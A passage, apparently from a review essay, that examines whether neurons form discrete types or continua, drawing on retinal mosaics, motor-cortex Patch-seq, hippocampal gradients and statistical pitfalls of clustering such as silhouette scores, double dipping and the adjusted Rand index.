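The best evidence for discrete types comes from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its light-sensitive cells send signals to bipolar cells, which pass them to ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell responds to light in one small patch of the scene, called its receptive field.

In many retinal types, the cells are spaced at regular distances from each other, in a pattern called a mosaic, and together cover the whole field of view. Researchers can use this pattern to check a classification, because a group that mixes two types will have some cells too close together, while splitting one type in two will leave holes in each half. Clustering cells by gene expression or by their responses to light doesn't use this spacing, so a regular mosaic is independent evidence that a group is a real type.

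Baden, Berens and colleagues (2016), in *The functional diversity of retinal ganglion cells in the mouse*, recorded 11,210 cells from 50 retinas. They loaded the cells with a dye that signals activity and filmed them while showing flickering light, moving bars and other patterns. After clustering the responses and adjusting some clusters by anatomical criteria such as cell size, they had 32 groups of ganglion cells. They then worked out a coverage factor for each group from its abundance and the size of its receptive fields:

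coverage factor = cells per mm² × area of one receptive field in mm²

The coverage factor is the average number of the group's receptive fields that cover any one point. It is 1 if the fields fit together without overlap and about 2 if they overlap by 30%. For example, a hypothetical type with 40 cells per mm² and receptive fields of 0.05 mm² has a factor of 2. Mixing it with a second type of the same density and field size would give 4, and splitting it into four equal parts would give 0.5 for each.

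The groups averaged 2.0, close to what earlier studies had found for single types. One group scored 7.7. Its cells respond to moving objects, and earlier research had divided such cells into four types that prefer different directions, so the score is about 1.9 per type. Several other groups seemed to contain more than one type, and Baden and colleagues thought the true number of types might be as high as 40.

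Spacing also supported classifying "mini" alpha ganglion cells separately from alpha cells, rather than as the small end of the same types. Alpha cells have large cell bodies, and for two kinds of alpha cell the team found smaller cells that responded to light in much the same way. The large and small cells formed separate mosaics, and a stain that marked the alphas did not mark the minis.

Baden and colleagues assigned only 71% of the recorded cells to a group, counting those assigned to groups of non-ganglion cells from the same layer. Leaving out hard cases can make groups look more distinct than they are, though some of the omitted ganglion cells belonged to known types and were left out only because they responded too weakly.

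The same types also appear when researchers measure other properties. Goetz, Jessen and colleagues (2022), in *Unified classification of mouse retinal ganglion cells*, recorded 1,859 ganglion cells one at a time while flashing spots of light of different sizes, and sorted the cells by hand into 42 types. They also obtained usable images of 136 of the cells and transcriptomes from 103, which let them match their types to published catalogues based on shape and on gene expression. All three kinds of catalogue contain about 45 types. These similar totals could be a coincidence, so the matched cells are stronger evidence. Of the 32 types with at least two imaged cells, 30 had members that were closer to each other in shape than the average pair of cells in the sample.

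Sorting by hand can introduce bias, so Goetz and colleagues trained a classifier on some of their labels and tested it on other cells. It chose the right type out of 34 for 59% of those cells, compared with 3% by chance, but it never recognised nine of the types. The team attributed this mainly to the small number of training examples. The catalogues also do not always match one to one, as three types that respond to motion in different directions all matched a single transcriptomic cluster.

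Ströh, Ebert and colleagues, in *Eyewire II* (June 2026), applied the spacing test to bipolar cells. They reconstructed cells from electron microscope images of almost 1 mm² of mouse retina and classified about 42,000 probable bipolar cells by the shape of their axon endings. Shape alone was enough to recover all 15 known types, which included 95% of the cells. Within each type the cells were regularly spaced, with very few too close together. The test also worked in macaques, where Kling, Brackbill and colleagues, in *Cell-type specific repertoire of responses to natural scenes* (2025), identified 12 types among 936 ganglion cells and confirmed each by its mosaic.

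Even so, the retina has unsettled cases. Ströh and colleagues found that the well-known A17 amacrine cells split into two clusters that differed mainly in the size of their branches, and they left open whether these were two types or one variable type. *Neuronal Diversity In The Retina* notes that cells of a single type can have far more elaborate dendrites at the edge of the retina. It also raises the question of whether two groups of ganglion cells that differ only in where their axons go should count as two types. Baden and colleagues note that ganglion cells in mice reach more than 40 targets in the brain, so counting such groups separately could raise the number of types considerably.

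Goetz and colleagues also asked whether types that are similar in one respect are similar in others. For each type, they listed its nearest neighbours by light response, by dendrite depth and by gene expression, and counted how many neighbours the lists shared. For many types, the overlap was little more than expected by chance. So retinal types are distinct from each other in all three respects, but two types with similar light responses may have quite different gene expression.

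### Families and t-types in the motor cortex

Scala and colleagues found nearly the reverse in the mouse motor cortex, where researchers cannot rely on mosaics. They used Patch-seq to record from more than 2,000 neurons, of which 1,329 passed the first quality checks. After they excluded neurons that matched no t-type well, 1,227 remained (817 inhibitory and 410 excitatory), covering 77 of the region's 90 t-types. They also traced the branches of about half of these neurons.

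To compare the families (subclasses), the team predicted each neuron's family from the families of the ten neurons that fired most like it. The predictions mostly agreed with the families assigned from gene expression. The main exception was a pair of excitatory families, IT and ET, whose firing overlapped heavily even though their axons go to different parts of the brain. Families separated best when the team used firing and shape together.

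A second analysis used a statistical model to select 25 genes and predict 17 electrical measurements from them. In cells not used to fit the model, it explained 38% of the variation in those measurements. The three most important combinations of genes were enough to separate the excitatory neurons and four inhibitory families (Pvalb, Sst, Vip and Lamp5) from one another.

Within a family, however, t-types with similar gene expression tended to fire alike. For 200 pairs of t-types from the same family, Scala and colleagues compared the difference in average gene expression with the difference in average firing. The two differences correlated at *r* = 0.60, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The 200 pairs involve only 50 t-types, so they amount to far fewer than 200 independent observations.

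This correlation does not by itself show a continuum. Discrete types could also produce it if types that separated recently were still alike in both respects, as related species are. Showing a continuum requires cells that lie between the averages of the types, and the evidence for these comes from single neurons. From one side of the Vip family to the other, the voltage across the cell membrane responded gradually faster to a current, with no jump at the borders between t-types. Some gradients were visible inside a single t-type. Neurons of the type Vip Mybpc1_2 differ in their rebound, a brief rise in voltage after an inhibiting current stops. Those with little rebound had gene expression that placed them near the border with a neighboring type that also has little rebound.

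Shape and position varied in the same way. Some Pvalb neurons in layer 5 of the cortex have small, bushy axons, while others have axons that spread sideways or extend up and down. Each form was most common in a different part of the range of gene expression, with intermediate forms in between. The IT neurons occupy nearly the full depth of the cortex, and their t-types, though named after layers, did not form a separate group for each layer. Layer 5 types whose gene expression was close to that of upper-layer types lay at the top of layer 5, and those closer to layer 6 types lay at the bottom. Across the eight IT types with enough cells, differences in gene expression correlated with differences in depth (*r* = 0.70).

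Scala and colleagues think cortical neurons fall into a few clearly separate families, within which gene expression, firing and shape vary together continuously. They compare the tree of cortical types to a banana tree, which has a few large leaves. If every t-type were discrete, the tree would look like an olive tree, with many small leaves.

This pattern has exceptions in both directions. Chandelier cells, which experts could already recognise easily by eye, belong to t-types that are clearly distinct from the other Pvalb neurons, and cells in the larger of these t-types also fired alike. But at least one t-type, Sst Pvalb Calb2, lies between the Sst and Pvalb families in gene expression, firing and shape.

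The contrast with the retina fits the idea that the retina has discrete types and the motor cortex has gradients. Along a gradient, cells that are similar in one respect should be similar in the others, as they were in the motor cortex, but this need not hold for discrete types. The comparison is only suggestive because the two teams measured similarity in different ways, and Goetz and colleagues first reduced each kind of data to two dimensions.

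### A gradient that runs through several types

Harris, Hochgerner and colleagues (2018) found a gradient that cuts across neuronal types in the hippocampus, a structure below the cortex that is important for memory. In *Classes and continua of hippocampal CA1 inhibitory neurons revealed by single-cell transcriptomics*, they sequenced 3,663 inhibitory neurons from the hippocampal area CA1. Anatomists had already studied CA1 thoroughly, so the team could compare its clusters with at least 23 previously described classes.

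Harris and colleagues sorted the cells by gene expression into 10 large groups, which they called continents, and 49 clusters. They matched 41 of the clusters to known types and suggested that the other eight might be new. Three classes with separate names in the literature all seemed to correspond to one cluster, which was isolated from the rest, so anatomists had apparently divided a discrete type too finely.

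Other clusters were sections of a continuum. One group of clusters ranged from neurons that contact the cell body of their targets to neurons that contact the dendrites, with no clear break between them. A clustering program divides such a range into several clusters. These are useful for describing roughly where a neuron falls in the range, but the neurons don't change suddenly at the boundaries between clusters.

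Harris and colleagues then found a single number per cell that predicted the activity of many genes at once. The genes that rose and fell with it were largely the same in different types. The team inferred from these genes' functions and the earlier literature that cells at one end of this gradient fire fast, use a lot of energy and contact their targets near the cell body, while cells at the other end fire more slowly and contact the far ends of dendrites, or other inhibitory neurons. They did not measure these properties in the sequenced cells, so the interpretation is less secure than the gradient itself.

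In Scala and colleagues' banana tree, variation is continuous within each leaf. This gradient does not fit that model well because it runs through several leaves in parallel. To describe a CA1 neuron fully, one would need both its type and its position on the gradient.

Continuous variation may also explain why different programs find different numbers of types in the same data. Harris and colleagues ran their own program on the 761 inhibitory neurons from Tasic and colleagues' 2016 catalogue of the mouse visual cortex and found 30 clusters, where the original analysis had found 23. The two results agreed almost completely on the large groups but differed on the fine ones. Some of the new divisions may still be real. For example, the original analysis had grouped neurogliaform cells with cells that resembled a known type, the single-bouquet cell. The new analysis separated them, and an independent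 Patch-seq study supported the split.

### Cells that belong to more than one type

Researchers who find a neuron between two clusters can put it in the nearer one, discard it, or record it as intermediate. Tasic and colleagues reported the intermediate cells in their 2016 catalogue. Bio-IT World's *Can Big Genomic Data Reveal the Fundamental Units of the Brain?* (2016) reports that the neuroscientist Joshua Sanes considered this one of the most interesting things about the study, since other groups might exclude such ambiguous data. The choice affects the dispute because a catalogue that leaves out every ambiguous cell will always seem to show discrete types.

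Some groups of neurons have no intermediate cells between them. Scala and colleagues note that the cortex has none between its excitatory neurons and its two main groups of inhibitory neurons, which arise in different parts of the embryonic brain. Cells of uncertain type appear lower in the tree of cell types, where the divisions are finer.

A more systematic approach gives every neuron a degree of membership in every type. Battaglia and colleagues (2013), in *Beyond the frontiers of neuronal types*, did this with fuzzy set theory, in which an item can belong partly to a set. They used 200 neurons from the cortex of young rats, with 43 measurements for each, mostly of firing but also of ten marker molecules and the depth of the cell. Their program looked for a small number of typical profiles, or archetypes, and gave each neuron a set of memberships that add up to 1. With only two archetypes,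 A and B, the membership in A is

*m*(A) = 1 / (1 + (*d*(A) / *d*(B))^*p*), with *p* = 2 / (μ − 1)

where *d*(A) and *d*(B) are the neuron's distances from the two archetypes and μ, which is always above 1, sets how fuzzy the result is. Suppose a neuron lies at a distance of 1 from A and 1.2 from B. At μ = 1.349, the value that Battaglia and colleagues chose, it belongs 74% to A and 26% to B. At μ = 1.1 it would belong 97% to A, which is close to an ordinary all-or-nothing assignment.

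The setting μ also affects the number of archetypes. At high values of μ, all the neurons formed one class. As the team lowered it, the excitatory neurons separated first, then fast-firing neurons with parvalbumin, then neurons with a molecule called VIP. Inhibitory neurons with somatostatin (the product of the gene Sst) and with neuropeptide Y separated last. Further archetypes appeared only within very narrow ranges of μ, so the team did not trust them.

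At the chosen setting, 40% of the neurons clearly belonged to one archetype and 42% were atypical. One neuron contained parvalbumin, somatostatin and neuropeptide Y, the distinctive molecules of three archetypes, and most of its electrical properties were intermediate as well. Battaglia and colleagues also counted "edge cells", which belong almost equally to two archetypes:

| Pair of inhibitory archetypes | Edge cells |
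|---|---|
| Parvalbumin and VIP | 0 |
| Parvalbumin and neuropeptide Y | 2 |
| Parvalbumin and somatostatin | 3 |
| VIP and neuropeptide Y | 4 |
| VIP and somatostatin | 5 |
| Somatostatin and neuropeptide Y | 8 |

Battaglia and colleagues assumed from the start that types have no strict borders, so the partial memberships are not evidence for this. The zero in the table is more informative, because the method allowed for cells between the parvalbumin and VIP archetypes, yet none appeared. There were also none between the excitatory neurons and any of these four. But a sample of only 200 neurons could easily miss a rare intermediate cell.

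Fuzzy membership suits a neuron that lies between two recognisable types, but it works less well for a gradient without natural end points, where the archetypes depend on the method. It also gave poor results for 33 neurons that fitted none of the archetypes. Battaglia and colleagues put these neurons in a leftover class called "Unidentified Firing Objects". Some of them may belong to a further type that the sample was too small to reveal.

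### Could noise produce the continuum?

Defenders of discrete types can reply that intermediate cells are an artifact of poor measurement. Stray and missing RNA would add noise to the measured transcriptomes of two discrete types, filling the gap between them.

A correlation between gene expression and firing doesn't show that the continuum is real, because noisy measurements of discrete types could also produce one. Suppose that one type fires 20 times a second and another 100 times, and that noise has blurred their transcriptomes. A neuron that seems slightly closer to the first type probably belongs to it, so gene expression would still predict firing to some extent. The way to distinguish the two explanations is to look at the cells in the middle, which should fire about 60 times a second if the continuum is real, whereas if noise put them there, about half should fire at 20 and half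 at 100.

Several observations by Scala and colleagues favour a real continuum by this test. Pvalb neurons in the middle of the range had axons of intermediate shape, and IT neurons with intermediate gene expression lay at intermediate depths. Stray RNA could not have changed a neuron's axon or its depth. However, the team did not test every gradient this way, and some may still be mixtures of two types.

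Damage during recording cannot account for the correlation of 0.60, because Scala and colleagues calculated the differences in gene expression between t-types from a separate set of cells, which nobody had recorded from. Had they used the recorded cells, neurons in poor health could have fired abnormally and also lost RNA, making gene expression and firing change together. The team made most of the recordings at about 25 °C, because neurons survive longer when cool, but repeated some at 34 °C, close to the temperature of a living brain, with 185 more neurons. The gradual change in rebound among the Sst neurons of layer 5 and the overlap in firing between IT and ET neurons both remained at the higher temperature.

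Zeng describes independent support from RNA measurements in brain slices, which need neither pipettes nor dissociated cells. In these slices, the order of IT neurons by gene expression again matched their order from the upper layers to the lower ones. Among inhibitory types of the same subclass, gene expression also changed gradually with depth. Noise in one technique would be unlikely to reproduce the order found with another.

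Scala and colleagues acknowledge that some of the variation within t-types may come from technical problems or from a neuron's exact location in the motor cortex. Noise therefore probably makes cortical types look more continuous than they are, but it is unlikely to explain all of the continuity.

A real continuum may also reflect gradual changes in cells' states rather than a continuum of types. Oligodendrocytes, non-neuronal cells that insulate axons, form a continuous series in transcriptomic data because the sample includes cells at every stage of maturity. Neurons could produce a similar series if some had recently been more active than others. Harris and colleagues point out that activity can change both gene expression and firing, but that the overall structure of the axon and dendrites probably stays fixed for life. Differences in activity might therefore explain part of a gradient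 in firing, but they probably wouldn't explain the gradients in axon shape and depth in the motor cortex.

### Where in the brain, and how far down the tree

According to Zeng, variation is usually discrete between subclasses and major types and often continuous between closely related t-types. Neurons at the two ends of a continuum can have very different transcriptomes, yet no statistical criterion gives an exact number of types in between. Zeng therefore wants catalogues to describe the continuum rather than only divide it into types. Scala and colleagues take a similar position, since they also keep the families and ask for models that combine discrete and continuous variation.

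The rule applies better to some regions than to others. In the retina, independent evidence supports most of the divisions between more than 40 types of ganglion cell. In the motor cortex, it supports only some of the divisions just below the level of the family. Scala and colleagues cite other studies that also found partly continuous variation in the hippocampus, the striatum and the cerebellum.

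Development may explain some of the difference. According to Zeng, excitatory neurons of the cortex form within the cortex, where signalling molecules lay out the future areas through gradual changes in concentration. These could well produce gradual differences between neurons, and excitatory types that several areas share often do change gradually from one area to the next. Inhibitory neurons form elsewhere and migrate into the cortex, and the visual and motor areas have the same inhibitory t-types but different excitatory ones. This cannot be the full explanation, because inhibitory neurons show gradients too.

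How finely to divide neurons also depends on which property one wants to predict. Zeng cites an experiment by Bugeon and colleagues, who recorded inhibitory neurons in the visual cortex of living mice and then identified their t-types. The t-types differed in how they responded when a mouse went from resting to running, but only the subclasses differed in their responses to visual features, such as the angle of a line or the direction of movement. Even t-types may be of little help in predicting where long axons go, because excitatory neurons of the same subclass send their axons to different combinations of places, and this variation does not readily follow the t-types.

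## How can a real cluster be told from one that the method imposed?

K-means, one of the oldest clustering programs, requires an analyst to choose the number of clusters, *k*, in advance. It places *k* centres among the data, assigns each cell to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its cells, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. This procedure can divide cells into groups even when there are no gaps between them.

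Suppose that twelve cells measure 1 to 12 on some scale, one cell at each whole number. With *k* = 2, k-means groups them best as 1–6 and 7–12, and with *k* = 3 as 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12. The sum of the squared distances between the cells and their cluster centres falls from 143 with one cluster to 35 with two, 15 with three and 8 with four. Each extra cluster improves the fit even though the cells are evenly spaced. Most other clustering programs also divide evenly spread data. The Leiden algorithm, for example, will cut a long, even chain of similar cells into sections.

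Analysts often judge clusters by the silhouette score, which is high when cells lie much closer to their own cluster than to the next one. For each cell,

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is its average distance from the other members of its cluster and *b* is its average distance from the members of the nearest other cluster. When k-means cuts the twelve cells in half, cell 2 scores 0.71 and cell 6, next to the cut, scores 0.14. The average over all twelve is 0.57, on a scale that ends at 1. An analyst who saw only this number might well conclude that there were two types.

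Plots can also show gaps between cells that form a continuum in the data. Papers on cell types usually show their data with t-SNE or UMAP, two programs that turn thousands of measurements per cell into a position on a flat map. Both are designed mainly to keep each cell close to its nearest neighbours. t-SNE adjusts its scale around each cell, so crowded and sparse regions look alike, and it can place cells that are moderately far apart in the data much further apart on the map. UMAP pulls neighbours together and pushes random pairs of other cells apart. With either program, a sparse stretch of a continuum can become an empty gap, and the width of a gap is a poor guide to how much the cells on either side differ.

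### Comparing the data with a single cloud

One remedy is to run the same analysis on artificial data that have no clusters. The analyst generates these data from a null model, which describes a single cloud of the same general shape as the real data. Clusters found in the real data count as evidence only if they score clearly better than those found in the artificial data.

Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied this test across the mouse cortex in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*. They used recordings that the International Brain Laboratory had made while mice turned a wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen for a drop of water. The image appeared on one side in 80% of trials for a while, then on the other side in 80%. For each of 13,733 neurons in 43 regions, the team fitted a model that predicts activity from eight variables, including the image's side and contrast,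 the mouse's choice, its whisker movements and the side currently more likely to show the image. This gave each neuron a profile of eight numbers for how strongly it responds to each variable.

The team then ran k-means on the profiles from each region and chose the *k* with the highest silhouette score. For comparison, they drew many artificial populations of the same size from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same averages and correlations between variables. They clustered each one and measured how many standard deviations the real score lay above the artificial scores. They ignored clusters that came mostly from a single recording session, and tested only regions with at least 50 neurons whose activity the model predicted well enough.

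In the primary visual cortex, k-means produced groups that seemed easy to interpret, such as neurons that respond to whisker movement. But several also appeared in the artificial data, because k-means divides any elongated cloud of points into sections with different average profiles. The real data still scored higher than the artificial data, so the region passed the test. The anterior cingulate area, in the prefrontal cortex, failed it, although its groups looked just as meaningful.

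Only three regions passed after Posani and colleagues corrected for the number of tests: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and the forelimb area of the primary touch cortex. Scores tended to fall from regions that receive sensory input to those involved in cognition (a rank correlation of −0.63 with a region's position in this order). The correlation was nearly the same (−0.62) in a second analysis that used each neuron's average firing in 16 combinations of conditions instead of the fitted profiles.

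When the team pooled neurons from several regions that had each failed the clustering test, clusters appeared in some cases. The combined touch and movement regions scored about 7 standard deviations above the null model, and a group of regions near the midline scored about 5. Posani compares this to a map of voters, which has clear clusters from afar but a mixture of opinions close up (Zuckerman Institute, *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, a summary of the version published in *Nature* in 2026). Pooling also increases the number of neurons, which makes smaller departures from the null model detectable. That cannot fully explain the result, though, because the pooled prefrontal regions still failed the test.

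A region can pass this test without containing discrete types. The test can rule out a single Gaussian cloud, but continuous data can have many other shapes. For instance, a very long row of evenly spaced cells has an average silhouette of about 0.63 when cut in half, compared with about 0.55 for a Gaussian. With enough cells, the row would pass the test despite having no gaps. Posani and colleagues say that the clusters in the regions that passed are not well separated.

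A region that fails the test may still contain types. The fitted model explained only 16% of the variation in a typical neuron's activity, and that much noise could blur the borders between groups. Types might also differ in ways that these eight variables don't measure. Posani and colleagues consider the simple task the main limitation of their study. The mice had practised only one task, often to excess, and testing them on several might reveal more groups.

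Other researchers have reported groups that Posani and colleagues' result would not predict. *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* reports distinct clusters in nine sets of responses from monkeys choosing between juices, also using a form of k-means and silhouettes. Salimian, Grier and Kaufman recorded nearly 40,000 neurons in the sensory and motor cortex of mice reaching for objects, and found four groups with characteristic responses, each spread across all the areas they recorded. Both studies used different tasks and criteria from Posani and colleagues', and the first used a different species, so they do not directly contradict that result. The way neurons were selected may explain some older reports of specialised types. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, Liam Paninski, a senior author of the Posani study, points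 out that experimenters who lower a single electrode into the brain can overlook quieter neurons that respond to many things.

### Testing clusters on the data that produced them

Held-out classification, the test that Yao and colleagues ran, cannot establish that types are discrete. Suppose we label cells 1–6 of the twelve evenly spaced cells "low" and cells 7–12 "high". We then hide one cell at a time and assign it to the group whose remaining members have the nearer average. For cell 6, the averages are 3 and 9.5, so the classifier correctly chooses "low". It classifies all twelve cells correctly, although the border between the groups is arbitrary.

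The classifier's accuracy measures how reliably someone could place a new cell on the correct side of the border, which is useful to a laboratory that wants to apply an existing catalogue to its own cells. Low accuracy shows that the groups overlap in the measurements the classifier used. A better test of whether a border matters is to predict a property that was not used in the clustering, as researchers did when they tested types of fly neuron against behaviour.

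A similar problem arises when an analyst clusters cells by gene expression and then tests which genes differ between the clusters. Because the program separates cells whose expression differs, some genes are bound to differ between clusters. A standard *t*-test on the low and high cells compares averages of 3.5 and 9.5 and gives *t* = 5.6, with a *p*-value of about 0.0002. The test assumes that the cells were divided without looking at their values, so the *p*-value is meaningless here. Statisticians call this reuse of the data "double dipping". Yao and colleagues' rule for keeping two clusters separate is open to the same objection, because it counted significantly different genes in the same data used to form the clusters. The rule also required the differences to be large, which gives some protection.

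*A knockoff calibration method to avoid over-clustering in single-cell RNA-sequencing* (DenAdel, Ramseier and colleagues) offers a way to correct for double dipping. The method adds artificial genes, called knockoffs, which resemble the real genes statistically but have no connection with cell type. It then clusters the cells using the real genes and the knockoffs together. The knockoffs show how large a difference clustering alone can produce. If no real gene differs between two clusters by clearly more than the knockoffs do, there is no good reason to keep the clusters separate.

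Another approach is to test each split while building the tree of types. *Significance analysis for clustering with single-cell RNA-sequencing data* (2023) describes a program that does this. At each fork, the program fits a statistical model that treats the cells from both branches as one population. It then repeatedly simulates cells from that model, splits them in two with the same clustering procedure, and measures how far apart the two groups are. It keeps the fork only if the real branches are further apart than almost all the simulated pairs. Because the simulated cells go through the same clustering, the comparison accounts for the separation that clustering produces even within a single population.

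The same test can check clusters produced by any other program. Applied to published atlases of the human lung and the mouse cerebellar cortex, it found several cases where analysts had divided cells too finely, but it also recovered types that earlier experiments had confirmed. Most popular clustering tools do no statistical testing of their results, according to *CHOIR improves significance-based detection of cell types and states from single-cell data* (2025).

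A test at each fork can still accept false clusters and miss real ones. It depends on a model of how RNA ordinarily varies within a single population, and in a very large sample even a small error in that model can make a meaningless split significant. A gradient can also pass the test, for the same reason that the evenly spaced row can score better than a Gaussian cloud. A rare type can be missed because its few cells may barely affect the difference between two large branches. If the program stops at that fork, it never reaches the lower fork where the rare type would have stood out.

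### Repeating the analysis

Another strategy is to repeat the clustering and see whether the same groups return. The analyst clusters a random subset of the cells, perhaps 80%, and repeats this with a new random subset a hundred times or more. For each pair of cells, the analyst calculates how often the two ended up in the same cluster in the runs that included both. Neuroscientists call this co-clustering. Pairs from the same discrete type should nearly always be together, and pairs from different types rarely.

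Co-clustering reveals some imposed clusters but misses others. If the data form a round cloud, no direction is best for cutting it in two, so the cut changes from run to run and many pairs of cells share a cluster in only some runs. A long cloud is best cut across the middle, so in the row of twelve cells, nearly every run will put cells 1 and 3 together and cells 1 and 11 apart. Only cells near the middle, such as 6 and 7, will change sides. Most pairs then look as stable as they would if there were two discrete types.

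Repeating the clustering on random subsets of the data also cannot remove an error that is present in every subset. For example, damaged cells may form the same false cluster each time. A real but rare type can disappear from the results. If the data include only four cells of that type, a random half will contain all four in only about one of every 16 draws, and the analyst may wrongly discard the type as unstable.

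To compare two whole groupings, researchers commonly use the adjusted Rand index (ARI). It is based on pairs of cells, so the names of the clusters and their order make no difference. Let *A* be the number of pairs that the first grouping puts together, *B* the number that the second puts together, *S* the number that both put together, and *N* the number of all possible pairs. Then

ARI = (*S* − *E*) / (*M* − *E*), with *E* = *A* × *B* / *N* and *M* = (*A* + *B*) / 2.

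*E* is the value of *S* expected by chance, and *M* is the value of *S* when the groupings are identical. The formula corrects for chance in the same way as the score DeFelipe and colleagues used to measure agreement between experts. Identical groupings score 1, chance agreement scores about 0, and worse-than-chance agreement scores below 0.

Suppose that one analysis divides six cells into {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, and another divides them into {1,2} and {3,4,5,6}. The calculation goes as follows:

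- The first grouping puts 3 + 3 pairs together, so *A* = 6.
- The second puts 1 + 6 pairs together, so *B* = 7.
- Both put together the pair 1–2 and the three pairs among cells 4, 5 and 6, so *S* = 4.
- Six cells form 15 pairs, so *E* = 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8, and *M* = 6.5.
- The ARI is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 1.2 / 3.7, or about 0.32.

The groupings differ only in where they put cell 3, and they match on 10 of the 15 pairs of cells. The ARI is much lower than 10/15 because two random groupings with clusters of these sizes would also match on many pairs. In a larger sample, moving one cell would change the ARI far less.

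A high ARI does not show that types are discrete. If two runs both cut the row of twelve cells in the middle, the ARI is 1. Large clusters also dominate the score because the number of pairs in a cluster grows roughly with the square of its size. Two groupings can therefore have a high ARI and still disagree completely about a rare type.

### Pushing neurons into clusters

Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025) used the ARI in *Learning to cluster neuronal function* to look for types of neurons based on how they respond to what an animal sees. They trained artificial networks to predict the activity of many neurons at once. All the neurons share most of the network, which turns an image or film into a map of visual properties. Each neuron has its own position on the map and its own list of weights, and its predicted response depends on the weighted sum of the properties at that position.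 Neurons with similar lists respond to similar things, so researchers can cluster the lists.

Earlier attempts to group neurons in the mouse visual cortex by their lists of weights had not produced well-separated clusters, and networks trained from different random starting points (seeds) gave groupings that agreed poorly, with low adjusted Rand indices (ARIs). The neurons might have no discrete types, or training might have left the weights too loosely determined for the types to show. Nellen and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by adding a pressure towards clusters during training. They argued that if types exist, this pressure should make the groups more consistent or improve the predictions.

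Their method, DECEMber, first trains the network normally for a few passes through the data and uses k-means to place the cluster centres. After that, training minimises

prediction error + β × clustering penalty

where β sets the strength of the pressure. The program repeatedly works out how strongly each neuron belongs to each cluster, then sharpens these memberships by squaring them and rescaling them to add up to 1. For two clusters of equal size, memberships of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.84 and 0.16. (For clusters of unequal size, the program also divides by each cluster's total membership, so that large clusters do not take over.) The penalty measures the distance between the actual and the sharpened memberships. To reduce it, training moves the neuron's weights towards the cluster that it already resembles most.

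An older method, Deep Embedding Clustering, uses a similar penalty but assumes all clusters have the same fixed width. Nellen and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail even on an easy problem. They simulated 2,000 neurons with weights close to 1 and 500 with weights close to 1.5. The fixed width was far too large, and the two centres soon merged. When all the centres coincide, every neuron belongs equally to every cluster and sharpening changes nothing, so the penalty drops to zero even though no clusters have formed. DECEMber, which also learns each cluster's width, recovered both groups.

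The next test used retinal ganglion cells from a marmoset, a small monkey, because their discrete types are well established. The team trained the network on 235 neurons and evaluated the clusters on the 145 that had a type label: 78 of one type, 40 of a second, 22 of a third and only 5 of a fourth. Across three seeds, the groupings had an average ARI of 0.96, higher than with k-means or a Gaussian mixture model applied after ordinary training. The clusters also matched the labels almost perfectly, including the five rare cells. The correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.81, so the pressure to form clusters had not spoiled the predictions.

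The rare cells came out separately, which the ARI alone would not show. If one run had separated them and another had merged them with the largest type, the ARI between the two runs would still have been 0.92. The match with the labels is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the labels also came from clustering. Earlier researchers had produced them by applying k-means++, a version of k-means that chooses its starting centres more carefully, to the neurons' receptive fields and the timing of their firing. Neither clustering was checked against gene expression or shape. In a second retina, with two types that are easy to tell apart, all three methods reached an ARI of 1.

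The main experiment used 54,569 neurons from the primary visual cortex of seven mice, recorded while the animals looked at natural images. Estimates of the number of excitatory types in this area range from 20 to 50, so the team tried 5 to 60 clusters in steps of five. DECEMber roughly doubled the ARI between networks trained from different seeds, compared with a baseline Gaussian mixture model fitted to the weights of ordinary networks. However, the ARI had no clear peak at any number of clusters.

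Nellen and colleagues expected that if the types were discrete, the ARI would peak at the true number of clusters, where groupings from different runs should agree best. With too few clusters, a program must merge some types, and it may merge different ones from run to run. With too many, it must split types that have no natural place to split, so the cuts will also vary. A continuum has no true number of clusters, so the ARI should change gradually, as it did. The team still found no sharp peak after varying the ordinary training from 5 to 40 passes and retuning the speed of learning.

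Increasing the pressure, β, gave a second piece of evidence. As β rose, t-SNE plots of the neurons showed increasingly clean islands, but beyond a certain strength the ARI stopped improving and the network predicted the neurons' responses less well. The islands had formed because training had removed differences between neurons that mattered for prediction. Choosing β from the plots alone would therefore have favored the strongest pressure, even though it produced the worst model.

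Nellen and colleagues infer from these results that excitatory neurons in the mouse visual cortex form a functional continuum. They interpret the doubled ARI as a sign of local structure, meaning that some neurons reliably resemble each other even though no borders surround them. They also cite independent studies that found no clear boundaries in these neurons' shape or electrical behaviour.

The doubled ARI may be partly due to a weak baseline. When the team fitted the Gaussian mixture model repeatedly to the weights of a single network, changing only the model's starting point, the groupings became very inconsistent as the number of clusters grew. Above 25 clusters, these groupings were about as consistent as DECEMber's groupings from three separately trained networks. Much of the baseline's inconsistency therefore came from the clustering itself, so a low ARI can result from a poor search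 for clusters as well as from an absence of types. When interpretability researchers group SAE latents, the latents themselves can also change with the seed, which adds another source of inconsistency.

The missing peak could also have causes other than a continuum. If types form a tree, the numbers of clusters at several levels may be about equally good, which could produce a broad plateau. Very unequal type sizes could also hide a peak, since the ARI depends mostly on the largest clusters. The marmoset experiment did not establish that a peak appears when types exist, because the team compared groupings into the four known types. It showed that DECEMber can find types when given the right number, which is an easier task.

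Noise could also have blurred the responses and filled the gaps between types. The correlation between predicted and measured responses was only about 0.4 in the mouse cortex, half the value in the marmoset retina. Or the measurements may have left out whatever distinguishes the types. Two types might respond alike to still images but send their axons to different places or, like some inhibitory t-types, respond differently to running.

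Posani and colleagues found that the primary visual cortex is one of the few regions with clusters. This seems to conflict with Nellen and colleagues' result, but the two teams recorded different neurons and measured different things. Nellen and colleagues studied only excitatory neurons from the upper layers and their responses to images, whereas Posani and colleagues used probes that pick up both excitatory and inhibitory neurons at many depths. The variables that contributed most to Posani and colleagues' clusters included whisker movement, the mouse's choice and the side where it could expect the image. These clusters were also poorly separated, and a non-Gaussian continuum could have passed the test for them. Both results are therefore compatible with a continuum among excitatory neurons, even if some other neurons in the area form discrete types.

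Nellen and colleagues recommend that future attempts to define types in this area combine responses with shape and gene expression. They note that in the retina, where types are discrete, clustering by responses alone gives coarser groups than clustering by several kinds of measurement together.

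## When does a cell type count as a natural kind?

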